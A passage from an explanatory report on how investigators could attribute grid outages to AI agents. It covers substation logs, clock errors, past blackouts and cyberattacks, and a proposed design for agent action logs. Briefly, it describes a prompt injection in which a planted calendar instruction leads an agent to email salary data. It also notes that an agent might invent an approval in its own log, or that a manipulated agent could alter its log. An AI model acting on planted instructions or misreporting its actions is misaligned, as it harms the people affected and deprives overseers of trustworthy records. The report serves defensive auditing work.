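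IEC 61850, a standard for communication in substations, comes closer to recording what an investigator needs. Its commands include an originator category, which Corna and Oliveira (2025) explain in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*. A command from an operator in a remote control centre has category 3, and an automatic command from the same place has category 6. The standard also provides for service tracking, which reports the result of every command, even those the device refused. In the paper's tests, a relay set to accept only local commands blocked both remote categories and reported the refusals.

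The category is only as reliable as the software that sets it. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, a manual page for a SCADA product, describes a single bit that marks a command as automatic. If the voltage agent used the same interface as the operators' screens and nobody set that bit, the relay would record a human command. Even a correct category 6 would not distinguish an AI agent from a script that restores service after a fault. A second field identifies the originator, but by default WinCC OA fills it with the computer name, project name and a driver number.

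Few utilities have these protections. In a February 2026 statement quoted by MeriTalk, CISA acknowledged that secure versions of industrial protocols had existed for more than two decades without wide adoption. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component could cost as much as the original. Operators also feared that an expired certificate might block a safety message, or that cryptography might delay protection messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

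Secure protocols also have to be configured correctly. OPC UA, which newer control software uses to exchange data, can authenticate devices and carry user credentials. But *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), a study of systems exposed to the internet, found that 35% had applied theoretically secure configurations incorrectly. These were in addition to the systems with other security deficits.

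CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly and encrypting them only where necessary. This would also help investigators, because signing makes changes to a command detectable while leaving it readable in a network capture.

### When a clock error reverses the order

To show that a command opened a breaker, investigators must first show that the command came before the breaker opened. The SCADA server and the relay usually timestamp their records using separate clocks. If the relay's clock is correct and the server's is half a second ahead, a command sent less than half a second before the breaker opened will have a later timestamp than the opening.

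| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA server sends the command | 14:03:07.200 | 14:03:07.700 |
| Breaker opens | 14:03:07.550 | 14:03:07.550 |

The command came 350 milliseconds before the breaker opened, but the records show it 150 milliseconds after. An investigator might conclude that the relay had tripped the breaker because of a fault and that the agent's command arrived too late to be the cause. A slow server clock could cause the opposite mistake, making a harmless command look like the cause of a trip that had already happened.

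Two time stamps establish an order only if the gap between them is larger than the two clocks' possible errors added together:

|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂

If the server's clock may be wrong by 500 milliseconds and the relay's by 1 millisecond, the recorded gap must exceed 501 milliseconds to show which event came first. The 150-millisecond gap in the example is too short to establish the order. Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout had the same problem with many more recorders.

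Satellite clocks can keep substation equipment within a millisecond of the correct time. Ordinary computers more often set their clocks over the network, where uneven delays add error. Salfati and Pease warn that network latency can produce considerable time differences between devices. After an outage, the best remedy is to find two entries made with the same clock. If the relay logged both the arrival of the command and the opening of the breaker, engineers can time that part of the sequence without the server's clock. Otherwise, they should measure the server's clock error before anyone corrects the clock. After 120 days, they would need old synchronisation logs to estimate the error.

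### What a historian leaves out

Historians can hold years of measurements because they discard readings that add little. One common method saves a new value only when it differs from the last saved value by more than a set amount, called the deadband. Another, swinging-door compression, discards points that lie close enough to a straight line between the points it keeps.

Suppose a historian receives a voltage reading every second and has a deadband of 2 kilovolts. The readings are 138.0, 136.6, 136.5 and 138.1. None differs from the first by more than 2 kilovolts, so the historian saves only 138.0, and a chart of the saved data shows a flat line. If the voltage agent had responded to the two lower readings, investigators might wrongly conclude that it had acted on a problem that did not exist.

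A smaller deadband would preserve this dip but would not capture events between readings. A fault lasting a tenth of a second, however large, can fall between two measurements taken a second apart. Investigators therefore need the historian's sampling and compression settings along with its data, because a flat line does not prove that nothing happened.

### The NIST procedure

This report uses the framework that Salfati and Pease wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the standard procedure for OT forensics. NIST appears not to have revised the framework since June 2022, although in 2025 the agency replaced the general incident response guide that the framework builds on.

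The framework has six phases. During routine operation, security analysts map the network and collect traffic, logs and copies of controller programs, while operators monitor the process and keep a log of events. When something goes wrong, the analysts and the maintenance team inform each other and look for a simple explanation. If they cannot find one, engineers do a deeper technical inspection. Management then decides whether to suspect a cyber incident. If it does, a response team copies further evidence, starting with whatever is likely to be lost first, and works to contain the problem. The last two phases cover the formal end of the incident and a period of closer supervision, with more detailed forensics if needed.

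An outage caused by the utility's own agent could be dismissed early in this process. The security analysts might have no alert, and the maintenance team would find a working breaker that had carried out an accepted command. Both teams could reasonably conclude that the event was operational and return to routine work, so nobody would copy the memory of the agent's computer. The framework also recommends comparing activity with a baseline of normal behaviour, but that baseline would include an authorised agent's traffic. The framework's lists of evidence do not include an agent's instructions, model version or action log.

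The procedure also requires extensive preparation, including synchronised clocks, a current network map, logs copied to a read-only store, and digital fingerprints of controller files to reveal later changes. Salfati and Pease suggest recording every operator action, if necessary by filming the whole screen. They acknowledge that many older systems offer little or no forensic data and that few engineers have all the necessary skills.

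Many organisations fall well short of these conditions. An infographic by the security company Dragos (2025), based on a SANS Institute survey, reports that 57% of organisations had an incident response plan specific to operational technology (OT), and that only one in eight could see activity at every stage of an attack on control systems. Ennis, Rossi and colleagues (2023) also observe in *Incident Response for Operational Technology (OT)* that restoring the process and protecting people often take priority over forensics.

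### Which questions the records can answer

Of the three parts of attribution, effect is the one these records can most often establish without an agent's own logs. If engineers saved the relay and synchrophasor data in time, and the clocks were accurate enough, investigators could show that a remote command opened the first breaker and that the second line then overloaded. They might still need a computer model of the network to decide whether the second line would have tripped that afternoon anyway.

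Investigators can normally trace the sender only as far as the SCADA server and its shared account. Signing measurements at their source would help investigators trust the readings, but it would not identify the sender, because the protocol never carried the sender's name.

The records contain the least information about why a command was sent. An operator's log might include the morning's approval, and the historian might show that the voltage was low, but neither would show the agent's reason for sending the command.

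## What past outage investigations could and could not establish

Investigators of real outages have met most of the difficulties in the hypothetical case, including clocks that disagree, missing logs and software whose role nobody noticed at first. No investigator has publicly attributed any of the outages described here to an AI agent. The cases show what investigators could and could not establish from ordinary records, and how long each finding took.

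### North America, 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The Task Force reports that the alarm function in the control-room software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14. Starting at 15:05, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and the operators received no alarm. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how they trusted out-of-date screens and discounted phone calls warning them of trouble. The wider blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

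The software contributed to the blackout without sending a command to any breaker. The harm came from what the operators did not see, so an investigator who searched the command log for a bad instruction would have found nothing. An AI alarm-ranking tool that stopped working could cause the same kind of harm.

Investigators soon identified the Ohio line trips as the start of the blackout, but putting the later events in order took far more work. More than 500 generating units tripped, most within a few minutes, and many companies held the records. Some recorders' clocks were not set to a common standard, and some overloaded computers stamped their entries late. The investigators worked through thousands of data items to build one sequence.

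Investigators can align two such records by finding the same electrical disturbance in both and shifting one clock until the disturbance times match. An AI agent's log is harder to align this way because only actions that changed something physical also appear in the substation's records.

The investigators also used computer simulations to estimate how the loss of each line had affected the load on the remaining lines. NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, described each cause listed in its own final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), as a necessary condition and verified that each had existed before the blackout began. Investigators of the hypothetical outage would have to check whether the agent's command was also a necessary condition and came before the outage began.

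Explaining why the alarms had failed took about eight weeks. Many people suspected Blaster, an internet worm that had started spreading three days before the blackout. Blaster could not have infected FirstEnergy's software, which did not run on Windows, but GE Energy, which made the software, did not immediately rule out that the worm had played a part. About six GE employees, working with the utility and outside consultants, went through roughly a million lines of code.

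Investigators found a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at almost the same moment. Two processes could write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The window for this lasted milliseconds, and The Register reports that the fault had never appeared in more than three million hours of operation. GE could reproduce the crash in its laboratory only by adding delays to slow the system while feeding it alarms.

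This is strong evidence, although a laboratory crash shows only that the code could have failed this way that afternoon. The fault could also damage the alarm logs that recorded its effects, since the patch GE sent to customers included a tool for repairing corrupted logs. The public heard about the fault only in February 2004, six months after the blackout (OODA Loop, 2004).

FirstEnergy could not have made this finding without the engineers and source code of its vendor, GE. GE also still had the version of the program that had failed. A utility investigating its voltage agent 120 days after an outage would need the agent's vendor to have kept the model version and settings that were running during the outage. Even then, a language model's randomness would make a rerun less conclusive than GE's test.

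### Spain and Portugal, 2025: generators too small to see

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:33. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual report in October 2025. The panel found that voltage had risen and generators had disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. It left the root causes to a final report planned for early 2026.

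Transmission operators had recorded voltage and frequency in detail, so the panel could describe the collapse closely. It had much less information about what had happened inside individual power plants and on local networks, because other companies held those records and some of the data it needed was missing. For example, demand on the local networks appeared to rise by about 317 megawatts in the minute before the largest disconnections, but the panel could not tell whether small generators such as rooftop solar panels had switched off or customers had used more power.

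This gap matters for AI because software increasingly controls large numbers of small devices. If an agent switched off thousands of home batteries at once, the transmission operator's instruments might show only a rise in demand. Investigators would have to get the explanation from the company that ran the batteries.

The Spanish government's inquiry took about seven weeks and found no evidence of a cyberattack. Such a finding is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. It also would not rule out a mistake by a company's own software, because investigators of cyberattacks look for intruders.

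### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016: from a moving cursor to an automatic program

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies by opening breakers at dozens of substations. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 230,000 people and attributes it to Sandworm, a state-sponsored group.

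The intruders used stolen credentials and the companies' own control software. Some of the best evidence that the operators had not sent the commands came from the operators, who saw the cursor move across their screens when they were not touching the mouse. An agent that sends commands through a software interface does not move a cursor, so nobody in the control room would see anything comparable.

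The intruders then wiped computers and overwrote the firmware, or built-in software, of devices that connected the substations to the control centres. Staff restored power within hours by operating breakers manually. About two months after the attack, US officials who had travelled to Ukraine published an account based on interviews and company documents. They acknowledged that they could not independently review the technical evidence. The United States charged named officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, nearly five years after the attack.

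A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers used malware that could by itself send breaker commands in several industrial protocols. A relay might have logged both kinds of attack the same way, as a remote command followed by an open breaker, even though a person had chosen the breakers in 2015 and a program operated them in 2016.

Security companies published their analysis of the malware in June 2017, six months after the outage. In 2019, more than two years after the outage, Dragos concluded from a further study that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, which could have led to physical damage when staff restored power, but that an error in the code had stopped them. Analysts could determine this purpose only because they had copies of the malware, which contained the steps the attackers intended. An AI agent might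 leave no such file unless somebody had saved its instructions and outputs.

### Poland, 2025: damaged controllers and missing logs

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a Polish manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national computer emergency response team published a month later, describes what happened to each type of device. At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that connected each site to the distribution operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

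| Equipment at the farms | What the attackers did | Evidence that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units | Loaded corrupted firmware, so the units restarted endlessly | Event log entries and the corrupted firmware |
| Mikronika controllers | Deleted all files | Some logs, which the manufacturer recovered |
| Protective relays (two cases) | Deleted files the relays needed to run | No recovered logs reported |
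| Firewalls | Restored factory settings | No complete logs from any device |
| Operator-screen computers | Ran a wiper, a program that destroys data | Windows records of a network login and of the wiper file's creation |

There was good evidence of what the attack did to the equipment. In the Hitachi firmware, the attackers had overwritten 240 bytes at the point where the program starts, so the processor reached an instruction it could not execute, restarted and reached it again. The file was also labelled as a version that none of the farms used, which suggests that the attackers had obtained it elsewhere. Hitachi Energy independently confirmed the explanation.

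The evidence of origin was much weaker because the best record of the attackers' logins, which would have been on the firewalls, was not available. CERT Polska established that the firewalls accepted logins from the internet without a second authentication step, that some had been vulnerable in the past, and that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites. It could not establish which of these weaknesses the attackers had used.

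CERT Polska concluded from other traces that the activity was at least partly automated. Devices failed in ascending order of network address, and when the attack was unsuccessful at one address, it did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. A person choosing targets by hand would be unlikely to work this way. But an AI agent that wrote and ran a simple script would leave the same pattern, so investigators cannot use the order of the failures to distinguish an agent from a conventional program.

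The investigators found signs of AI in a wiper used against the manufacturing company. One function differed in style from the rest of the script and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would probably not have written. They judged that a language model had likely generated the function, but this does not show that an AI agent chose the targets or ran the attack. The script had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it to help identify the attackers.

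Far more evidence survived at the large heat and power plant, where security software stopped a wiper that was already running on more than 100 machines. Investigators used the remaining logs to trace suspicious activity back to March 2025, but could not fully confirm that the intruder they saw between March and July was the one who returned late in the year. The attackers had also added a firewall rule that allowed all traffic to one device and turned off logging for that traffic, so there were no log entries for investigators to recover.

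Experts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska compared the servers and routers used in the attack with known networks and matched them to a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) reports is linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET, a security company, compared the malware with earlier samples and attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities but considered them too general to support an attribution. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists both attributions. The disagreement does not affect the finding that the corrupted firmware disabled the controllers.

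### Poland, 2025: a stopped turbine blamed on contractors

A smaller Polish plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, came under attack at about seven the same morning. A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so plant staff assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated the event as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an investigation that took more than three months.

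According to plant staff, somebody had switched the PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. About half an hour after the attack began, while the attacker was still in the network, the operators started restoring the PLCs to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. This shortened the outage but deleted the logs stored on the PLCs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them.

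The investigators used network logs to find another PLC, which contained a mobile modem and had been the attacker's way into the plant. The attacker had damaged the PLC's storage before leaving. Specialists prepared to remove its memory chip in a laboratory, but the examination yielded no useful data.

The investigators had no logs from the PLC, so they tested possible explanations one at a time. They first suspected that the PLC had been exposed to the internet, but ruled this out by checking which devices of that type had been visible on Polish internet addresses. They then learned that the PLC held a SIM card for a private mobile network, which a distribution company used to communicate with energy sites. Logs from the mobile operator showed connections to the PLC from a router at a wind farm that the attacker had also broken into.

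The attacker had reset that router too, but it ran an old software version that kept its event database after a factory reset, including the attacker's logins. CERT Polska matched the database entries and the mobile operator's logs with traffic records from the plant, and reconstructed a path from the internet through the wind farm and the private network to the turbine's controls. The agency made the case public in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* on 8 August 2026, more than seven months after the attack.

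The investigators could not determine how the attacker had obtained the router's password, why the attacker had connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day, or whether the attacker had changed anything on two motor drives. They concluded with high confidence from the timing of the requests that a program had reconfigured a group of network devices. As at the wind farms, the evidence showed that a program was used but not what kind.

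The investigation of the hypothetical outage could go wrong in the same way at the start. If the utility's staff had been working on the first line that day, they might blame themselves or a contractor for the open breaker, reset the equipment and restore supply. They would have done nothing improper, but the relay's record of a remote command could be gone within the hour. The Polish investigators had reason to look again because other sites had come under attack that morning, whereas an error by a single utility's agent would produce no such warning.

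The case also shows the value of records held by a third party. The attacker and the plant's staff had between them erased the logs on the most important devices, but neither could reach the mobile operator's logs. A model vendor or cloud provider might hold similar records for a utility's AI agent, but investigators could use them only if the company kept them long enough and agreed to release them.

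### United Kingdom, 2026: a shutdown with little public evidence

A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack targets small power generator*, reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, said nobody had lost power but did not comment on who was responsible or on when and where the incident happened. The date and the four-day duration therefore rest on press accounts.

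Newspapers blamed hackers linked to Iran, and The National (2026) named a suspected group, CyberAv3ngers. The government has not formally attributed the attack to anyone. Several outlets carried the story, but SecurityWeek notes that they largely relied on the Telegraph's account, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Even what was reported to the National Cyber Security Centre is unclear. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) relays the Telegraph's statement that the centre received a report of the attack. The Irish Times (2026) writes that the centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. Both could be true if, as a government source told the Telegraph, the site was well below the size at which operators must report cyber incidents.

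Neither the government nor the centre has said how the attackers got in. It is also not publicly known which equipment they reached, which logs survived, or whether they stopped the generator themselves or the operator shut it down as a precaution. A precautionary shutdown would mean that no hostile command had stopped the plant. US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, but no public evidence connects such scripts to the British plant.

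## Action logs for AI agents

In the outages described so far, investigators could infer that a program had been at work only from side effects, such as the order in which devices failed. A utility that runs its own agent can instead decide beforehand what to record. The basic record is an action log, with one entry for each tool call. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can use, such as one that reads a voltage or operates a breaker. To show where a command came from, the log must link it to one agent and to the person the agent was acting for.

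### One record, field by field

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It recommends logging, for each tool call, the task, the agent's authority, the chain of delegation at that moment, the tool's inputs and outputs, the result of any permission check, and links to the information that led to the call. In a control system, the log also needs to record the target device and the account that delivered the command.

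The table shows what one entry might contain for the command in the hypothetical outage. In this example, the utility has given the agent its own identity and sends the agent's commands through a tool gateway, a separate program that checks each call before passing it on. The voltage agent leaves switching to a sub-agent. A real entry would also include the date and time zone.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
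|---|---|---|
| Command identifier | `c-81f04` | Gateway |
| Agent identity | `switch-agent-3`, certificate 5D21 | Certificate checked by the gateway |
| Delegation chain | `operator-114` → `voltage-agent-1` → `switch-agent-3` | Signed grants of authority |
| Authority granted | Operate breakers 8 to 15 until 18:00 | Signed grants of authority |
| Tool and arguments | `operate_breaker(breaker=12, action=OPEN)` | Gateway |
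| Target device | Breaker 12, North substation | Gateway's device list |
| Account used | `svc-control` | Gateway |
| Time sent; time of reply | 14:03:07.160; 14:03:07.240 | Gateway's clock |
| Permission check | Allowed under rule 31 | Gateway |
| Human approval | Batch 52, step 17, approved by `operator-114` at 08:41:10 | Approval system |
| Server's reply | Accepted; received 14:03:07.680, replied 14:03:07.720 | SCADA server's clock |
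| Observed result | Breaker 12 open at 14:03:08.400 | SCADA server's clock |

The agent identity and the account are separate fields because the SCADA server still receives only the shared account name, `svc-control`. With this entry, investigators could tell which of the account's users sent the command.

The device an agent names in its arguments can also differ from the device the tool acts on. The tool has to translate "breaker 12" into a device address, and if its device list is out of date, a correct request could open the wrong breaker.

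A permission check shows that the utility's rules allowed the call, whereas an approval shows that a person accepted that step. If the agent had added the step itself, the approval field would be empty, but a loosely written rule might still have allowed the command. The log should also include refused and failed calls, because if the agent had first tried three other breakers without success, the substation would have no record of those attempts.

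The server's reply and the observed result answer different questions. "Accepted" means that the server took the request, not that the breaker moved.

The third column matters because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. Language models sometimes invent plausible details, so an agent that filled in the approval field itself could cite an approval that never happened. The gateway should instead look up the approval in the system where the operator gave it. Prompts, reasoning text and model versions are part of decision provenance.

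### From the operator to the sub-agent

Surapani and colleagues divide the parties to a tool call into five layers: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. Each layer can authenticate to the next even if nobody records the whole chain. They call the result an attribution gap, in which a command arrives with valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised.

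Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The survey did not single out control rooms, so the figure for utilities could be higher or lower.

Current products cover part of the attribution chain. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents in the cloud, every call can be traced to the role the agent runs under, but not to the person behind the request. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, covers the step from the agent's software to the tool's server but does not preserve the chain behind that step.

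Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard, an access token (a short-lived digital pass) can identify a person and the agent acting for that person in separate fields. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the new token can nest the earlier agent's entry inside the sub-agent's, so that the token lists the whole chain. The gateway can then copy the chain into the log.

Each grant should also be narrower than the one before it. The operator might let the voltage agent operate breakers 8 to 15 until 18:00, and the voltage agent might let its sub-agent operate only breaker 12 for ten minutes. In the sample record, the sub-agent received the full range. The origin of the command would be the same either way, but investigators would see that the utility's controls were looser than the job required.

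Even a complete chain of signatures proves only that the holder of each key sent the messages signed with it. It does not prove that the operator intended a particular command, because the model chose the tool calls to carry out an approved task, or that the agent still had sole control of its key. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly, and then act under a trusted agent's name.

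### What the agencies advise

Government guidance covers much of the sample record, but all of it is voluntary. In its December 2025 guidance on OT, CISA advises utilities to list their AI components and log their inputs and outputs. It recommends configuring logs so that investigators can trace AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. It also recommends giving the AI an identity distinct from the usual machine or user identifiers, which an agent logged only as `svc-control` would not have.

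CISA's example audit trail is for a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can only read OT data. The trail contains timestamps, inputs and outputs, which may be enough for a system that only gives advice. The audit trail for an agent that operates breakers also needs to record the approval, the account and the target device.

The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance goes further on identity, although it mainly covers office IT and refers readers to CISA's guidance for OT. It recommends that developers give each agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates, and that a trusted registry list every agent. It also recommends logging tool use in human-readable form, recording each grant of authority with its expiry time, and keeping a unified log of exchanges between agents.

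The same guidance describes how such logs can fail. In one scenario, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which one caused an error. Long reasoning chains and repeated background material can also make logs very large while adding little useful information. Neither set of guidance specifies a retention period or a standard list of fields, so two utilities could follow both and still keep logs that investigators cannot easily compare.

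NIST is at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February 2026, it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asks in the paper how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Surapani and colleagues report that the paper also calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

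The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term some US agencies now use in place of AI.) NIST has also started a blog series on agent identity. Its second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. A utility buying an agent today therefore has no finished NIST standard for agent identity to cite in the contract.

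NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, one of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Their definition of a control incident includes an agent moving physical equipment without authorisation. It excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, because the agencies treat those as instructed. Whether the 14:03:07 command met the definition would therefore depend on the reason for it.

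Researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 and published ten principles for managing the risks of agents that July. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions, both while it works and afterwards. Under this principle, the developer builds the logging, and the organisation that deploys the agent configures and protects it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent. The principles record a consensus among experts and have no legal force.

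### Where to capture the log

A utility can record an agent's actions in four places, each with its own blind spots.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Each tool call, the task behind it and the sub-agent involved | What a tool does after the call; everything, if the agent's software fails |
| Tool gateway | Identity, arguments, permission check and reply | Calls that take another route; steps inside the agent |
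| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including by scripts | The purpose of an action; which agent acted, if several share one program |
| Network | Messages to the SCADA server and substations from any sender | Encrypted contents; which agent or person was behind an address |

The easiest place to start logging an agent's actions is the software that runs it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The software gives the model a list of messages containing its instructions and the request. The model replies with a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the list, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Saving this list would provide a nearly complete action log.

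However, a log inside the agent is only as secure as the agent. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used open-source agents and found that all four controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming messages. If such an agent kept its log in an ordinary file, an attacker who manipulated the agent might be able to alter the log too. The four are general-purpose assistants, not control-room products, but a utility should check for the same weakness before relying on an agent's own log.

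A gateway avoids this problem by running separately, though it has less context. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar invitation containing a planted instruction to email somebody's salary details to an outside address. A gateway at the email service would receive a valid credential and an outside recipient, but not the invitation that prompted the message. Only a check in the software coordinating the agent, with access to the task's history, could connect the two, though a call that bypassed that software could be caught only at the service. The example concerns blocking calls, but the same limits apply to recording them. A gateway in front of the SCADA server would record a valid request to open breaker 12, but not the faulty voltage reading that may have led to it.

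Operating-system records matter when an agent can run scripts. The gateway might log one call to a script, while the operating system records that the script started a second program, which connected to the SCADA server. This is one way tools can act outside the monitored system, a risk the Australian Signals Directorate raises. CISA recommends collecting access logs and network flow logs for AI systems. These would show the connection but not necessarily the command.

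For a voltage agent, the best arrangement is probably a log inside the agent and another at the gateway, with a firewall that blocks every other route from the agent's computer to the SCADA server. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. If the gateway is the agent's only route and its log is complete, a command from `svc-control` that appears in the SCADA log but not in the gateway's log must have come from one of the account's other users.

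### Trace formats

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already gives software engineers a common format for this kind of record. It organises records into traces. Each trace covers one task and consists of spans, each of which describes one operation and gives its start and end times. Every span carries its own identifier, its trace's identifier and usually the identifier of the span that started it. An investigator can use these identifiers to rebuild the task as a tree, from the first request to each tool call.

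OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, with standard names for their fields, such as `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. In the 2025 versions, the project still classed these conventions as under development, so field names could change between releases. A utility that keeps traces for years should save the version of the conventions with them.

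Engineers designed these traces to find software faults, and the usual settings can leave gaps in the evidence. Recording tool arguments and results is optional because they may contain sensitive data. Without them, the trace might show that the agent called `operate_breaker` but not which breaker it opened. Many organisations also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. At a sampling rate of 10%, there would be a 90% chance that the trace containing the 14:03:07 command had not been kept.

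The tree can show that the voltage agent's span started the sub-agent's span, but not that the voltage agent had the authority to delegate the switching. The 2025 conventions have no standard fields for a delegation chain, a human approval or a breaker, so a utility would have to add its own.

### Joining the agent's log to the SCADA log

The agent's log can show that the agent asked for breaker 12 to open, while the SCADA log shows that the server accepted such a command. Investigators need to establish that the two entries describe the same event. The simplest way is for the gateway to send its command identifier with the request and for the SCADA server to store it:

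`14:03:07.680 | svc-control | OPEN | breaker 12 | accepted | ref c-81f04`

If the server has no field for an outside reference, it may return its own event number, which the gateway can store instead. Giving the agent its own SCADA account would take even less work, because the server's log would then identify the agent without anyone having to match records. The two methods work best together, since an account identifies the sender but not the task.

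Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries by time, device and action. Suppose that the programs using `svc-control` send 2,000 commands a day, spread evenly. A one-second window would then contain about 0.02 unrelated commands on average (2,000 ÷ 86,400), and few of those would involve breaker 12. But control commands come in bursts, especially during the disturbances that investigators most need to explain. Matching by time is least reliable then, because commands fall close together and a restoration script and an agent may both be operating the same breakers.

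Matching by time also requires a common clock, or at least a record of how far apart the clocks were. The gateway can measure the difference with each command. It notes when it sent the request (T₁) and received the reply (T₄), and the server reports when it received the request (T₂) and replied (T₃). The server's clock is ahead by approximately:

θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

The error in this estimate is at most half the time the messages spent travelling:

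((T₄ − T₁) − (T₃ − T₂)) / 2

With the seconds from the sample record, θ = ((7.680 − 7.160) + (7.720 − 7.240)) / 2 = 0.500, so the server's clock was about 500 milliseconds ahead of the gateway's. The messages spent a total of 40 milliseconds in transit, so this estimate could be off by up to 20 milliseconds in either direction.

This would resolve the earlier example in which a fast server clock made the command appear to come after the breaker opened. The server recorded sending the command to the substation at 14:03:07.700, or 14:03:07.200 after correction. The relay recorded the breaker opening at 14:03:07.550. If the gateway's clock was within 10 milliseconds of satellite time and the relay's within 1, the total possible error is 31 milliseconds, far less than the 350-millisecond gap, so the command came first. Because the four times are in the log entry, investigators could repeat the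 calculation 120 days later without having to find old synchronisation records.

Common industrial protocols cannot carry the identifier to the substation, so investigators still have to match the server's log with the relay's log by time and device.

### How much there is to store

People usually object to detailed logging because of the volume of data. The daily volume is roughly the number of entries multiplied by their average size. If the voltage agent checks the network once a minute and makes ten tool calls each time, mostly to read measurements, it produces 14,400 entries a day. At 2 kilobytes each, they take up about 29 megabytes.

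Saving all of the model's input would take far more space. Suppose each check involves five calls to the model, each containing 80 kilobytes of text, or very roughly 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

| What the utility keeps | Per day | Over 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker commands only (200 a day) | 0.4 megabytes | 48 megabytes |
| All tool calls | 29 megabytes | 3.5 gigabytes |
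| Full text of every model call | 576 megabytes | 69 gigabytes |
| All tool calls by 50 such agents | 1.4 gigabytes | 173 gigabytes |

Compression should shrink these figures considerably, because successive model calls repeat most of the same text. The figures also depend heavily on how often the agent acts. An agent that checked the network every second would produce 60 times as much data. Even then, its tool calls would come to 1.7 gigabytes a day, compared with 108 gigabytes for a full capture of the network link in the earlier example.

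Storage is therefore a weak reason for a utility not to keep an action log, though the utility has more reason to consider storage before saving the full text. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends storage-efficient methods that preserve critical information. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. That would save space, but a utility might class reading a sensor as low-risk and discard the faulty measurement that led the agent to open the breaker. At 29 megabytes a day, it could keep every reading.

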